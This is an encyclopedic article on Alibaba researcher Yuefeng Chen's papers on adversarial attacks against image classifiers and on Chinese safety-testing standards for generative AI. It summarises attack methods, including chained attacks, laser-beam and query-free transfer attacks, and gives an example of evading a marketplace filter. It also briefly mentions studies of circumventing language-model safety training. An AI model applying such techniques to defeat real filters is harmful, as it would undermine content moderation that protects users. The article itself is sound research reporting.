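# Yuefeng Chen's work on adversarial robustness and language model safety evaluation at Alibaba

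## Yuefeng Chen, his group at Alibaba and the terms of the field

Yuefeng Chen (陈岳峰) is a researcher at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. He works on adversarial robustness, the study of how machine-learning models behave when someone deliberately alters their inputs to make them fail. Since 2024 he has also worked on testing the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He wrote nearly all of his published work with colleagues at Alibaba and at Chinese universities, and most of it concerns image models. Some of the resulting software carries the name of the Alibaba Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory (AAIG).

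Little else about Chen is public, so this account of his career relies on his publication list. On the *Yuefeng Chen* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography, his joint work with Alibaba colleagues begins in 2019 with a paper on editing images by written instruction. Four preprints followed in November of that year, three of them on adversarial attacks or defences. The image work reached its full output in 2021, with eight conference papers, including Composite Adversarial Attacks, which combines known attacks automatically. In 2022 and 2023 the work shifted towards training more robust models and building benchmarks for them, alongside a few papers on speech recognition.

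Chen's work expanded to language models in May 2024 with the preprint of S-Eval, a system that generates safety tests for them, but his work on images continued. The dblp page *Hui Xue 0001*, which covers Chen's most regular senior co-author up to February 2026, lists the two as co-authors on EasyRobust, a toolkit for robust image models (March 2025). It also lists them on a filter that looks for risky content while a model is still producing its answer (October 2025) and on *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a guardrail model, which is a separate model that checks the prompts and answers of a deployed one. Chen has also co-authored studies of how the safety training of language models can be circumvented.

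In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work. Chen is second author on 15 and first author on none of the 26 conference papers on his dblp page that his Alibaba co-authors identify as his. The only joint Alibaba paper that lists him first is a competition report, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021). He is fourth author on S-Eval and seventh of fifteen on YuFeng-XGuard.

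Other people share Chen's name, and automatic profiles mix them up. The dblp page for the name lists papers on inferring PINs from a typist's arm posture on video and on eavesdropping through pulse sensors, which are easy to mistake for his because they are also security research. It also lists papers on commercial contracts and on battle damage to equipment. None of Chen's regular Alibaba co-authors appears on these papers. The Rankless profile for *Yuefeng Chen* credits a single scholar with 648 citations in computer vision and lung medicine, so the figure is useless as a measure of Chen's influence. A 2012 paper on visual tracking is probably his, since it reappeared as a preprint in March 2019, the same month as the group's first preprint.

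### Colleagues, laboratory and the limits of the evidence

Hui Xue, of Alibaba Group in Beijing, is usually the last author on the image papers, a position senior researchers tend to take. Xiaofeng Mao is first author on Composite Adversarial Attacks and EasyRobust. Xiaodan Li led papers on attacking image search and on testing classifiers with edited photographs, and Ranjie Duan led several on unusual forms of attack, one of which used a laser beam. Yuan He, another frequent co-author, was a staff engineer in the company's Security Department, according to Alibaba's proposal for a 2019 contest.

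The group also had steady partners at Tsinghua University. Xue and He helped to organise the 2021 workshop *Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* at CVPR, one of the main computer-vision conferences, and Chen's competition report came out of one of the workshop's two contests. Google Brain had run a contest with a similar format in 2017, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Three Tsinghua co-authors of that report, Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, also co-wrote Chen's report four years after the Google Brain contest.

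There is little public information about AAIG. Alibaba's GitHub page for the laboratory lists four code repositories, including EasyRobust and the code for a 2022 attack paper, but no public members. The evidence linking Chen to the laboratory therefore comes from the papers and their code.

Searches in Chinese and English found no talk, interview or essay in which Chen sets out his own views. The closest is *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, an article from the Chinese data-science community DataFunTalk about a 2022 paper on which Chen is second author. It survives as a condensed repost without the name of a speaker or writer. In it, the AAIG team says companies hesitate to train models against attacks because the training costs several times as much and often makes the models less accurate on ordinary images. The team considers the cost tolerable but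 the lost accuracy "a fatal barrier to deployment".

That is a practitioner's judgement, and Chen may well share it, but nothing shows that the wording is his. Outsiders also cannot tell which co-author proposed a method or pressed for a caveat, because a joint paper contains what its authors agreed to publish. The papers do not establish how Chen thinks Alibaba should act on a bad test result.

### Terms from work on image models

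The basic notion is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered so that a model gets it wrong although a person would still judge it correctly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in their review *深度学习中的对抗性攻击和防御* ("Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning"), stress this gap: the alteration hardly affects human judgement and yet leads the model to unexpected outputs. Let f be a classifier, x an image, y its true label and x′ the altered image. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

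f(x′) ≠ y  and  ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The left-hand condition means that the classifier's output differs from the true label. On the right, ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on that change. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel of brightness 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. An example would be a photograph of a handbag with faint noise added that still looks like a handbag but that the classifier labels a kettle.

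There are other ways to measure the change, and some attacks have no budget at all. The contest in Chen's report was about these unrestricted attacks. The organisers of the CVPR workshop define them as large and visible modifications that fool the model without disturbing a human viewer, and consider them the greater threat in practice. Without a budget, a formula can't determine whether an attack is legitimate, so a person has to look at the picture.

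Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 photographs right and 45 of them right after an attack, its robust accuracy is 45 percent. Ideally the figure would count only images that the model classifies correctly under every alteration within the budget, but researchers can rarely check them all, so they run an attack and count the images the model still gets right. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might bring the same model down to 30 percent. The workshop's organisers said they held a contest in attacking defended models because stronger attacks had broken some published defences, which made it very difficult to judge the rest. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, is now commonly used to compare models because it at least tests them all in the same way.

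Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it during the training itself. For instance, a network learning to recognise stop signs would see, at each step, stop signs carrying the noise most likely to mislead it at that moment. In symbols, with θ for the model's adjustable weights, δ for the alteration and L for the loss (a number that grows with the model's error), the aim is

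min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it. The extra computation that the AAIG team mentions comes from the attack, because a ten-step attack adds about ten passes through the network to every ordinary training step.

Attackers seldom have access to a company's model. The survey *对抗样本生成、防御与应用研究综述* ("Adversarial example generation, defense, and application"), by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internals, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not. One kind of black-box attack sends the target many queries and learns from the replies. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead builds the adversarial example on an available model, called the surrogate, and uses it against the target. For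 example, a seller of banned goods could alter a product photo to fool a freely downloadable classifier, then upload it to a marketplace whose filter the seller has never seen.

Models also fail when no one is attacking them. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as when a detector trained on street photographs has to find cars in a watercolour. A model can be robust to attack without being very robust to distribution shift, and vice versa.

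Parts of this vocabulary do not apply to language models. A sentence has no pixel values, so it has no obvious ε. Whether an answer is harmful is a judgement, often a legal or political one, and for a company in China the state has written down much of what counts as harmful.

### What Chinese rules require of a generative AI service

The basic regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services of 2023. Under it, a company whose public service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must file the service with the cyberspace authorities. A service that only calls a model another company has already filed needs just a lighter registration with the local office. Companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly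 filed services from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Once online, an application must display the name of the model behind it and the filing or registration number.

The technical detail is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it as *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) on 25 April 2025, with effect from 1 November 2025. Its predecessor was TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. GB/T means the standard is recommended, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, registration and testing, so companies have good reason to follow it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), considers it unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese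 companies compete so hard and release models so fast.

Alibaba Cloud and Zhejiang University were among the organisations that drafted the text. The individual drafters include a Ren Kui and a Qin Zhan. Zhejiang University's *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*, a description of its cybersecurity centre's team, gives the same names for the centre's head and contact person. S-Eval has a co-author named Kui Ren, very probably the same man. Neither Chen nor Xue is among the named drafters.

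The standard divides the risks of generated content into 31 types in five groups. The last column gives the minimum number of test questions for each type.

| Group | Types | Examples | Questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
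| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in medicine or finance | 20 |

The question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, and the company must update it at least once a month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, which leaves the company free to choose the subjects of the remaining 870. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions for checking by hand and at least 1,000 for checking by keywords or classification models. In both samples, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The rate applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company cannot reach it by placing a guardrail model behind a weak one.

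A model could pass such a test by refusing every delicate question, so the company must also have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs. In samples of at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The company must assess the model again after an important update and, while the service runs, monitor inputs for malicious attacks, including adversarial ones.

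The 90 percent rate is in the body of the standard, but the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal limits are in an appendix that SAMR marks as informative, meaning reference material. Chance also affects results near the threshold, so a model with a true rate of 89 percent would pass a single random sample of 1,000 questions about one time in six.

The larger uncertainty is how difficult the questions are. By definition, they should be able to draw risky output from the model under test, but the appendix specifies only how many each risk needs and how often they must change. A company that writes easy questions will reach 90 percent more easily than one that writes hard ones, much as an image model looks more robust under a weak attack.

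## Attacks on image models as tests of their security

An image model's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it as well as on the model. Between 2020 and 2022, Chen and his colleagues published several attacks that were either stronger than the usual ones or of a kind the usual ones don't cover. The classifiers they broke are now out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but a weak attack can still make a vulnerable model look safe.

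### Composite Adversarial Attacks

A tester normally picks a few attacks from a software toolbox and sets their strength and number of steps from experience, often without knowing how the defence works. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), on which Chen is second of six authors, argues that this leads testers to misjudge a model's security. Most attacks follow the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the error fastest. The paper gives the example of gradient obfuscation, in which a defence scrambles the gradient without making the model any harder to fool. A tester who tries only gradient-based attacks will then overestimate the model's robustness.

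The authors therefore let a search algorithm choose the attacks and chain them together. The usual way to combine attacks is to run each one separately and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. In a composite attack, each attack starts from the image that the previous one produced. For a chain s of N attacks,

s(x) = A_N( … A₂( A₁(x) ) … )

The early attacks move the image towards the boundary where the classifier's label changes, so the later attacks don't have to move it as far. In the paper's illustration, rotating and shifting an image and then adding one step of noise gave an error rate 26 percent higher than trying the two attacks separately and keeping the better result.

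Each attack in the chain changes the image, and the combined changes could exceed the perturbation budget. A re-projection step between attacks compares the image with the original and removes any excess. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel that started at 120 and has reached 128 cannot go higher, but the next attack can still lower it to as little as 112.

Since extra steps usually do extra damage, the search also has to count their cost. It looks for the chain with the lowest value of

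L = −(number of images misclassified) + α · (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N)

where tᵢ is the number of steps in attack i and α is a small weight. The steps stand for gradient evaluations, the number of times an attack has to compute the model's gradient, which is most of what an attack costs.

The pool holds 32 operations: six attacks limited by the largest change to a pixel, six limited by the overall size of the change, 19 with no such limit, and one that leaves the image alone. When the limit is on the largest change to a pixel, each place in the chain has seven options: the six attacks of that kind and the operation that leaves the image alone. Each option comes in eight strengths and eight step counts, which gives 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 possibilities per place and about 90 million chains of three. A genetic algorithm starts from 20 random chains, then recombines and mutates the better ones to produce ten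 new chains in each of 40 generations. The search tried about 420 of the 90 million chains and took three days on one graphics processor. Against one adversarially trained model, the chain it found left a robust accuracy of 49.18 percent, compared with 52.09 percent for the best of 100 random chains.

The authors tested the method on 11 published defences, seven of them for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. PGD is the standard multi-step gradient attack.

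| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | Composite attack, searched for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.95 | 49.25 | 49.18 |
| TRADES (trades accuracy against robustness) | 53.47 | 51.28 | 51.10 |
| AdvPT (adds pre-training) | 57.21 | 54.92 | 54.69 |
| MMA (enlarges the margin between classes) | 50.04 | 41.44 | 40.69 |
| JEM (energy-based classifier) | 9.21 | 8.15 | 7.28 |
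| PCL (separates the classes inside the network) | 8.12 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Semi-Adv (adds unlabelled images) | 61.83 | 59.53 | 59.38 |

The PGD column supports the argument about hand-picked attacks. Under PGD, MMA is only two points less robust than standard adversarial training, but under the composite attack the gap is more than eight points. AutoAttack had already revealed nearly all of that gap, and robust accuracy under the composite attack is less than one point lower than under AutoAttack in every row. The difference between the two attacks was larger on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 40.03 percent under AutoAttack to 38.21 percent under the composite attack on one model, and from 21.54 to 19.27 percent on another.

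The difference was drastic when the attacks had no pixel budget. Mao and colleagues tested the two leading defences from a contest in telling birds from bicycles. Both had scored nearly 100 percent against each of the contest's warm-up attacks, which included fog, blur and rotation. When the researchers chained those attacks, for instance by applying fog twice and then a little optimised noise, accuracy dropped to around zero. The defences had evidently learned to resist the individual attacks and little else. Mao and colleagues offer sample pictures, rather than the judgements of a panel, as evidence that people could still recognise the objects.

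"Composite Adversarial Attacks" also describes its method as six times faster than AutoAttack. That figure compares 800 gradient evaluations with 4,850 and excludes the three days spent searching for a chain of attacks. A tester can reuse a chain instead of repeating the search, and one found on a CIFAR-10 model did slightly better than AutoAttack on three other network designs and three other datasets. The paper doesn't guarantee, though, that a chain will work against a different defence.

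Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, put the gain over AutoAttack at up to 1 percent, which fits the CIFAR-10 results but understates those on ImageNet. They mainly criticize the search as too narrow. It chooses among ready-made attacks, each with its own loss function (the quantity the attack tries to increase). Some of these attacks work without the model's gradient, but the search cannot change the network to remove a layer that hides the gradient. Their tool also searches over loss functions and changes to the network. It can delete a layer from a copy of the model, or replace the layer's gradient with an approximation, then build the adversarial example on the copy and try it on the original.

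The tool produced between 3 and 51 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 models, although the highest figure required a longer run with eight attacks in a row. In one experiment, an energy-based classifier had 5.15 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues then added a defence that compresses the image and distorts the classifier's output scores, and the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack rose to 15.27 percent. Their tool removed the distorting layer and brought the figure back to 5.24 percent, so the defence had weakened the test but left the model about as vulnerable as before.

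On five of the best adversarially trained models, by contrast, the tool's gain over AutoAttack was always below 0.1 point. A wider search therefore helps mainly when a defence works in a new way. Testers in 2025 and 2026 still use AutoAttack to compare adversarially trained image models and build a tailored attack for an unusual defence. The 2025 EasyRobust toolkit from Chen's group tests with AutoAttack alone rather than the group's own composite attack.

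### Attacks that a pixel budget leaves out

A high score under AutoAttack applies only to changes within the budget. Two 2021 papers led by Ranjie Duan and co-authored by Chen show how much that budget excludes.

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removes detail from an image, whereas most attacks add something to it. The attack converts the image into frequencies, where low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high ones carry fine texture. It then rounds the strength of each frequency to a multiple of some interval, much as JPEG compression does. A strength of 47 becomes 50 with an interval of 10 and 40 with an interval of 20, so wider intervals lose more detail. The attack adjusts the table of intervals step by step until the classifier fails.

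Rounding gives the attack no useful gradient to follow, because a tiny change in the interval usually changes nothing and occasionally changes the result by a whole step. The method therefore replaces rounding with a smooth curve that gets steeper as the attack proceeds. With ordinary rounding, the success rate fell from 97.2 to 5 percent.

The attack's limit applies to the table of intervals and has no fixed equivalent in pixel values. The attack fooled ResNet50, a standard classifier, on all 2,000 test images at the loosest limit and on 98.55 percent at the tightest. The choice of detail mattered more than the amount, since simply reducing the colours to four bits left the classifier 93.5 percent accurate. The attack's images were closer to the originals than those of PGD on a computed measure of perceptual similarity, which was used to judge how visible the changes were.

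They then tested the altered images against four defences that filter or compress the input. AdvDrop still succeeded between 80 and 96 percent of the time, and PGD between 62 and 91 percent. These defences try to remove added noise, but they can't restore missing detail. JPEG compression recovered fewer than 30 percent of the AdvDrop images at every quality setting.

Adversarial training was the most effective defense. AdvDrop succeeded against it 44.5 percent of the time, and the other attacks succeeded between 41.6 and 43 percent of the time. But to save computation, Duan and colleagues made the images using an ordinary model and then tested them on the adversarially trained one, so a direct attack would probably succeed more often. Some of the model's errors may also be ordinary mistakes, since the rates are so close together and adversarially trained models tend to be less accurate even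 on unaltered images.

The other paper, *Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021), with Chen as fourth of seven authors, uses a visible change. A laser pointer is shone at an object so that a camera records a coloured stripe across it. To find an effective beam, a program simulates one on a photograph, randomly changes its wavelength, angle, position, width or intensity, one at a time, and keeps each change that lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack succeeded 72.8 percent of the time with one start and 95.1 percent with up to 200 restarts from different beams. It needs only the classifier's confidence scores and took 834 queries on average.

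The authors then reproduced the beams with three 5-milliwatt pointers and a phone camera. Indoors, against a black background, they fooled the classifier every time on a banana, a conch and a stop sign. Outdoors, they succeeded 77.43 percent of the time on a stop sign. One fixed yellow beam, added digitally to the photographs without any search, caused errors on 58.93 percent of them. The classifier often treated the beam as part of the object or as a separate object. For example, it labelled a king snake under yellow light as corn, and beams of other colours raised the number of images labelled as candles or volcanoes.

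The stop sign result is limited evidence about real traffic because the experiments tested a classifier on single photographs, and Duan and colleagues name moving scenes as a weakness of the method. They count it as a kind of stealth that the beam may last only an instant, but Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, object that laser and projector patterns look artificial and attract attention. Daylight is another obstacle. *Adversarial Laser Spot*, a follow-up paper on a related method, presents its attack as the first using light to work in the daytime.

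Training on images with random simulated beams reduced the attack's success rate to 77.2 percent and tripled the number of queries it needed, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. This is a partial defence against one attack, and it requires the developer to anticipate that attack.

The two papers show different gaps in using the pixel budget to measure danger. A laser stripe changes some pixels by far more than 4/255, so a test within the budget never includes it, even though a driver would still recognise the stop sign. AdvDrop's changes are hard to see, but the budget measures how much each pixel changes, not which details disappear. Robust accuracy at 4/255 is still useful for comparing models against the same kind of noise, but a company assessing its exposure also has to consider what an attacker could do to the picture or to the scene in front of the camera.

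### Attacking a model that nobody outside has seen

Keeping a model secret may not protect it from these attacks. Although the laser attack needs the classifier's scores and most transfer attacks assume a surrogate trained on similar data, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe an attack that needs neither in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. Their attacker has no access to the target model or its training data, does not know which classes the model distinguishes and sends it no queries. Chen is the third of seven authors.

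The attacker does have ImageNet and the many free classifiers trained on it. With these the authors train a generator, a network that takes in an image and outputs an altered version. They run the original x and the altered version x′ through an ImageNet classifier and compare the features at a layer L in the middle, written f_L. Training adjusts the generator's weights θ to solve

min over θ of cos( f_L(x′), f_L(x) )  with  ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 10/255

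The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Earlier generators targeted the classifier's final output, which is specific to ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The middle layers respond to more general features that a classifier of birds or cars is likely to use too. After one pass through 1.2 million images, the generator can alter a picture from any source in a single step.

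The authors add two modules to reduce the dependence on ImageNet:

- Random normalisation shifts and rescales the brightness values at random during training, so that the generator meets images with different statistics. The spread of values in ImageNet, for instance, is about twice that in a set of photographed house numbers.
- Domain-agnostic attention averages all the feature maps at the chosen layer into one. Single maps can fix on the background, but the average tends to pick out the object, and the training then gives those areas more weight.

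They tested the attack on four coarse-grained datasets, with classes such as "ship" and "dog", and three fine-grained ones, whose classes are bird species, car models and aircraft models. The table shows the average accuracy (%) after attack when the surrogate was VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier.

| Attack | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.42 | 90.85 |
| Best earlier method | 65.97 | 66.49 |
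| Beyond ImageNet Attack | 59.94 | 51.07 |
| With random normalisation | 57.30 | 43.17 |
| With domain-agnostic attention | 59.66 | 40.65 |

The reported average improvement over earlier methods was up to 7.71 points on the coarse-grained datasets and 25.91 on the fine-grained ones. Fine-grained classification is probably easier to disrupt because it depends on small details, such as the shape of a wing.

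Results varied widely around the averages. With the attention module, one aircraft classifier's accuracy fell from 92.23 to 15.36 percent, while that of a car classifier of another design fell only from 92.97 to 61.52 percent. House number classification was much harder to attack, and accuracy stayed at 88 percent even under random normalisation. An attacker who sends no queries cannot know in advance which of these cases applies, or which module would work better.

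Secrecy therefore gives a company some protection, but not enough to rely on. Limiting the number of queries or flagging suspicious ones doesn't help against an attacker who sends none before the real attempt. That attacker can't know in advance whether an image will fool the classifier, but this matters much less to someone uploading a thousand pictures of banned goods than to someone with a single chance. Zhang and colleagues tested research classifiers rather than a company's filter, and their perturbation budget of 10/255 was larger than the 4/255 or 8/255 common in robustness tests. However, a company can easily measure its own exposure, because the code is public under AAIG's name and the company, unlike the attacker, can check how many of the altered images its classifier gets wrong.

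## Building and measuring robust image models

Adversarial training is the most effective known defence against altered images, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. The AAIG team considers this loss serious enough to rule out deployment. Between 2021 and 2025, Chen and his colleagues looked for ways to make models robust with less loss of accuracy. They also built tests for failures that occur without an attacker.

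### A more robust transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and uses a step called attention to combine information across them. By 2021 researchers had proposed many variants that were more accurate or needed less computation, but some were much easier to attack. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021), on which Chen is third of eight authors, compared several of them. One variant, PVT-Small, and a standard transformer, DeiT-S, both classified 79.9 percent of unaltered images correctly. Under a one-step gradient attack, accuracy fell to 26.6 percent for PVT-Small and 40.7 percent for DeiT-S.

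To find which design choices were responsible, the researchers changed one part of a tiny transformer at a time and retrained it after each change. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Change | Clean | Attacked | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 | – |
| Prepare the patches with convolutions (small sliding filters) | 73.6 | 23.2 | Yes |
| Prepare them with attention between neighbouring pixels | 74.9 | 25.4 | No, too costly |
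| Remove all information about position | 68.3 | 15.8 | No |
| Lower the resolution for the last two of 12 blocks | 74.8 | 24.3 | Yes |
| Raise the resolution in the first four blocks | 73.4 | 17.0 | No |
| Limit attention to local windows | 69.1 | 21.0 | No |
| Add convolutions to the feed-forward layers | 73.9 | 31.9 | Yes |
| Average all patches at the end instead of using a summary token | 72.4 | 28.4 | Yes |

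The largest gain came from adding a convolution to the feed-forward layers. These layers normally process each patch on its own, but the convolution lets neighbouring patches influence each other. The paper's proposed explanation is that this adds local information while keeping attention across the whole image, which is lost when attention is restricted to local windows. That is plausible, but the experiments only measure the effect of each change and don't test the explanation.

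The combined network, the Robust Vision Transformer, also has two optional additions. In ordinary attention, every patch has a query, a key and a value, collected in the matrices Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key, and the network divides it by a constant, √d, to keep the numbers in a manageable range. Position-aware attention scaling adds a learned multiplier for every pair of positions, stored in a matrix W:

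softmax( QKᵀ ⊙ W/√d ) V

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A small multiplier weakens the link between two positions, so noise in one corner of a picture has less effect elsewhere. The other addition, patch-wise augmentation, randomly crops, flips or adds noise to individual patches during training, on top of the usual changes to the whole image.

On the tiny network, the scaling raised accuracy under attack by at most 0.6 points over ordinary position information, while the augmentation raised it from about 35 to 42 percent. In the next larger network, most of the improvement came from the basic design. The three networks below each have 22 to 23 million adjustable weights.

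| Test | DeiT-S | Robust Vision Transformer | With both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| One-step attack | 40.7 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| Five-step attack | 16.7 | 26.2 | 28.2 |
| Cartoons, art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 42.2 | 46.9 | 47.7 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 29.4 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Error under blur, noise, fog and similar (ImageNet-C, lower is better) | 54.6 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

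Robustness improved on every test with no loss of clean accuracy. But the attacks were weak, with at most five steps and a budget of 1/255, and Mao and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. None of these networks had adversarial training, so a strong attack at 4/255 would probably reduce their accuracy to almost zero. The design is better seen as a good starting point for a defence.

### Adversarial training with visual words

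In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022), Mao, Chen and colleagues keep the network the same but change the adversarial examples used to train it. They drew on work with language models, where adversarial training often improves accuracy instead of reducing it. They suspected that this was because text is discrete. Changing one word in a sentence can produce something like an ordinary typo, but a camera would not produce anything like optimised pixel noise.

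They therefore translate images into something like text, using a ready-made network called VQGAN. Each training step works as follows:

1. VQGAN encodes the image x as a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned vocabulary of 16,384 "visual words". It then decodes the words into an image Q(x) that looks almost the same as x.
2. The classifier processes Q(x), and the program computes which changes to the pixels would raise its error fastest.
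3. The program adds a small step δ in that direction to the original image and runs x + δ through VQGAN. Some vectors are now closest to a different word, so the decoded image Q(x + δ) has slightly different content.
4. The classifier trains on Q(x + δ) with the original label.

In the notation used earlier for adversarial training, the aim is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(Q(x + δ); θ), y) ]

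The step size, rather than a limit on pixel changes, controls the strength of the attack. At the standard setting, 3.8 percent of the visual words change. Tracing the gradient back through VQGAN would more than triple the memory and computation, so the authors treat Q(x) as x when they compute δ. Training then takes 3.5 times as much computation as normal, compared with 11 times for adversarial training with a ten-step attack.

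The table compares three versions of ResNet50. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for the ImageNet-C error.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13 | 36.17 | 24.09 | 76.70 |
| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 63.86 | 38.25 | 20.94 | 85.14 |
| Discrete adversarial | 76.52 | 41.90 | 27.27 | 74.16 |

A vision transformer gained more, with clean accuracy rising from 79.91 to 81.46 percent and ImageNet-C error falling from 54.50 to 44.65. The method also helped object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when labels are correct and boxes fit tightly. One YOLOv3 detector's mAP rose from 21.19 to 23.38 on corrupted images and barely changed on clean ones, from 40.30 to 40.41. The researchers tested only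 small detectors because VQGAN takes too much computation on large images.

They attribute the preserved accuracy to the new training images staying close to real ones. ResNet50 standardises its internal signals using the average and spread of each batch, and images with unusual statistics distort this process. Over 1,000 batches, the correlation between the statistics of clean and discrete adversarial images peaked at 0.95, higher than for ordinary adversarial examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because the vision transformer doesn't standardise by batch and still benefited more. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy also remains. With a step four times as large, ResNet50 resisted the one-step attack better, but its clean accuracy fell to 74.28 percent.

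In a control experiment, the authors replaced 3.8 percent of the visual words at random instead of adversarially. Under the one-step attack, ResNet50 scored 12.19 percent with ordinary training, 29.01 percent with random replacements and 30.66 percent with adversarial ones. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from training on slightly altered reconstructions, which don't require an attack. The adversarial choice mattered somewhat more on ImageNet-R, where it added 1.7 of the 5.7 points gained.

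The 2022 paper includes AutoAttack, and the method improved robustness against it, but only at perturbation budgets up to 1/255. The paper gives good reason to use the method to improve general accuracy, but only weak evidence for using it instead of adversarial training against a determined attacker.

### Edited photographs and collected drawings

Tests such as ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R had become standard by this time, so new methods might have been good at those tests and little else. The group built two new tests in 2023.

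In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited photographs one property at a time. They started with 4,352 pictures of animals in 373 classes and applied 11 edits to each, which gave 47,872 images. Five edits change the background, four change the animal's size, one changes its position and one changes its orientation. Chen is the second of six authors and one of two corresponding authors.

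The editing tool is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. To change the background, the program uses a mask to keep the animal fixed and steers the rest of the picture towards simpler or busier textures. To resize or move an animal, the program removes it, fills the gap, and blends the altered animal back in. Such editing could leave traces that confuse a classifier. To test for this, the researchers added and removed noise without making an edit, and ResNet50's accuracy fell by only 1.97 points.

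The real edits reduced accuracy far more. Across seven common classifiers, a busier background lowered accuracy by an average of 9.23 points, and shrinking the animal to 5 percent of the picture lowered it by an average of 18.34. ResNet50 lost 21.26 points when the animal was shrunk and 26.46 when the small animal was also placed at random, so moving it accounted for only about five points.

Robustness on older tests carried over unevenly. The table shows how many points different versions of ResNet50 lost, averaged over the edits.

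| Training | Accuracy before editing | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.69 | 15.72 |
| Adversarial | 81.96 | 18.99 |
| On images with altered styles (SIN) | 91.57 | 16.98 |
| AugMix (mixes several distortions) | 93.50 | 14.70 |
| Debiased (balances shape and texture) | 93.34 | 14.22 |
| Modern recipe with many standard augmentations | 94.55 | 11.82 |

SIN had reduced the error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, but made the model more sensitive to these edits. Li and colleagues suspect that the model relies too much on shape, since it mistook a small sea urchin for an acorn even while attending to the right part of the picture. The modern recipe helped more than any of the specialised methods.

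The benchmark can also guide improvements to a model. After finding that ResNet50 depended on backgrounds, the researchers randomly swapped the backgrounds of 8,781 training images. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test rose from 77.5 to 79.0 percent, and the ImageNet-C error fell from 68.6 to 65.8. The benchmark covers only animals, partly because the diffusion model was poor at drawing people.

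In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested object detectors on existing images instead of making new ones. Chen is second of seven authors. The team searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" and labelled 26,624 objects in 6,782 images. The objects belong to the same 80 categories as COCO, the standard detection dataset, but appear in bad weather, paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos or sketches.

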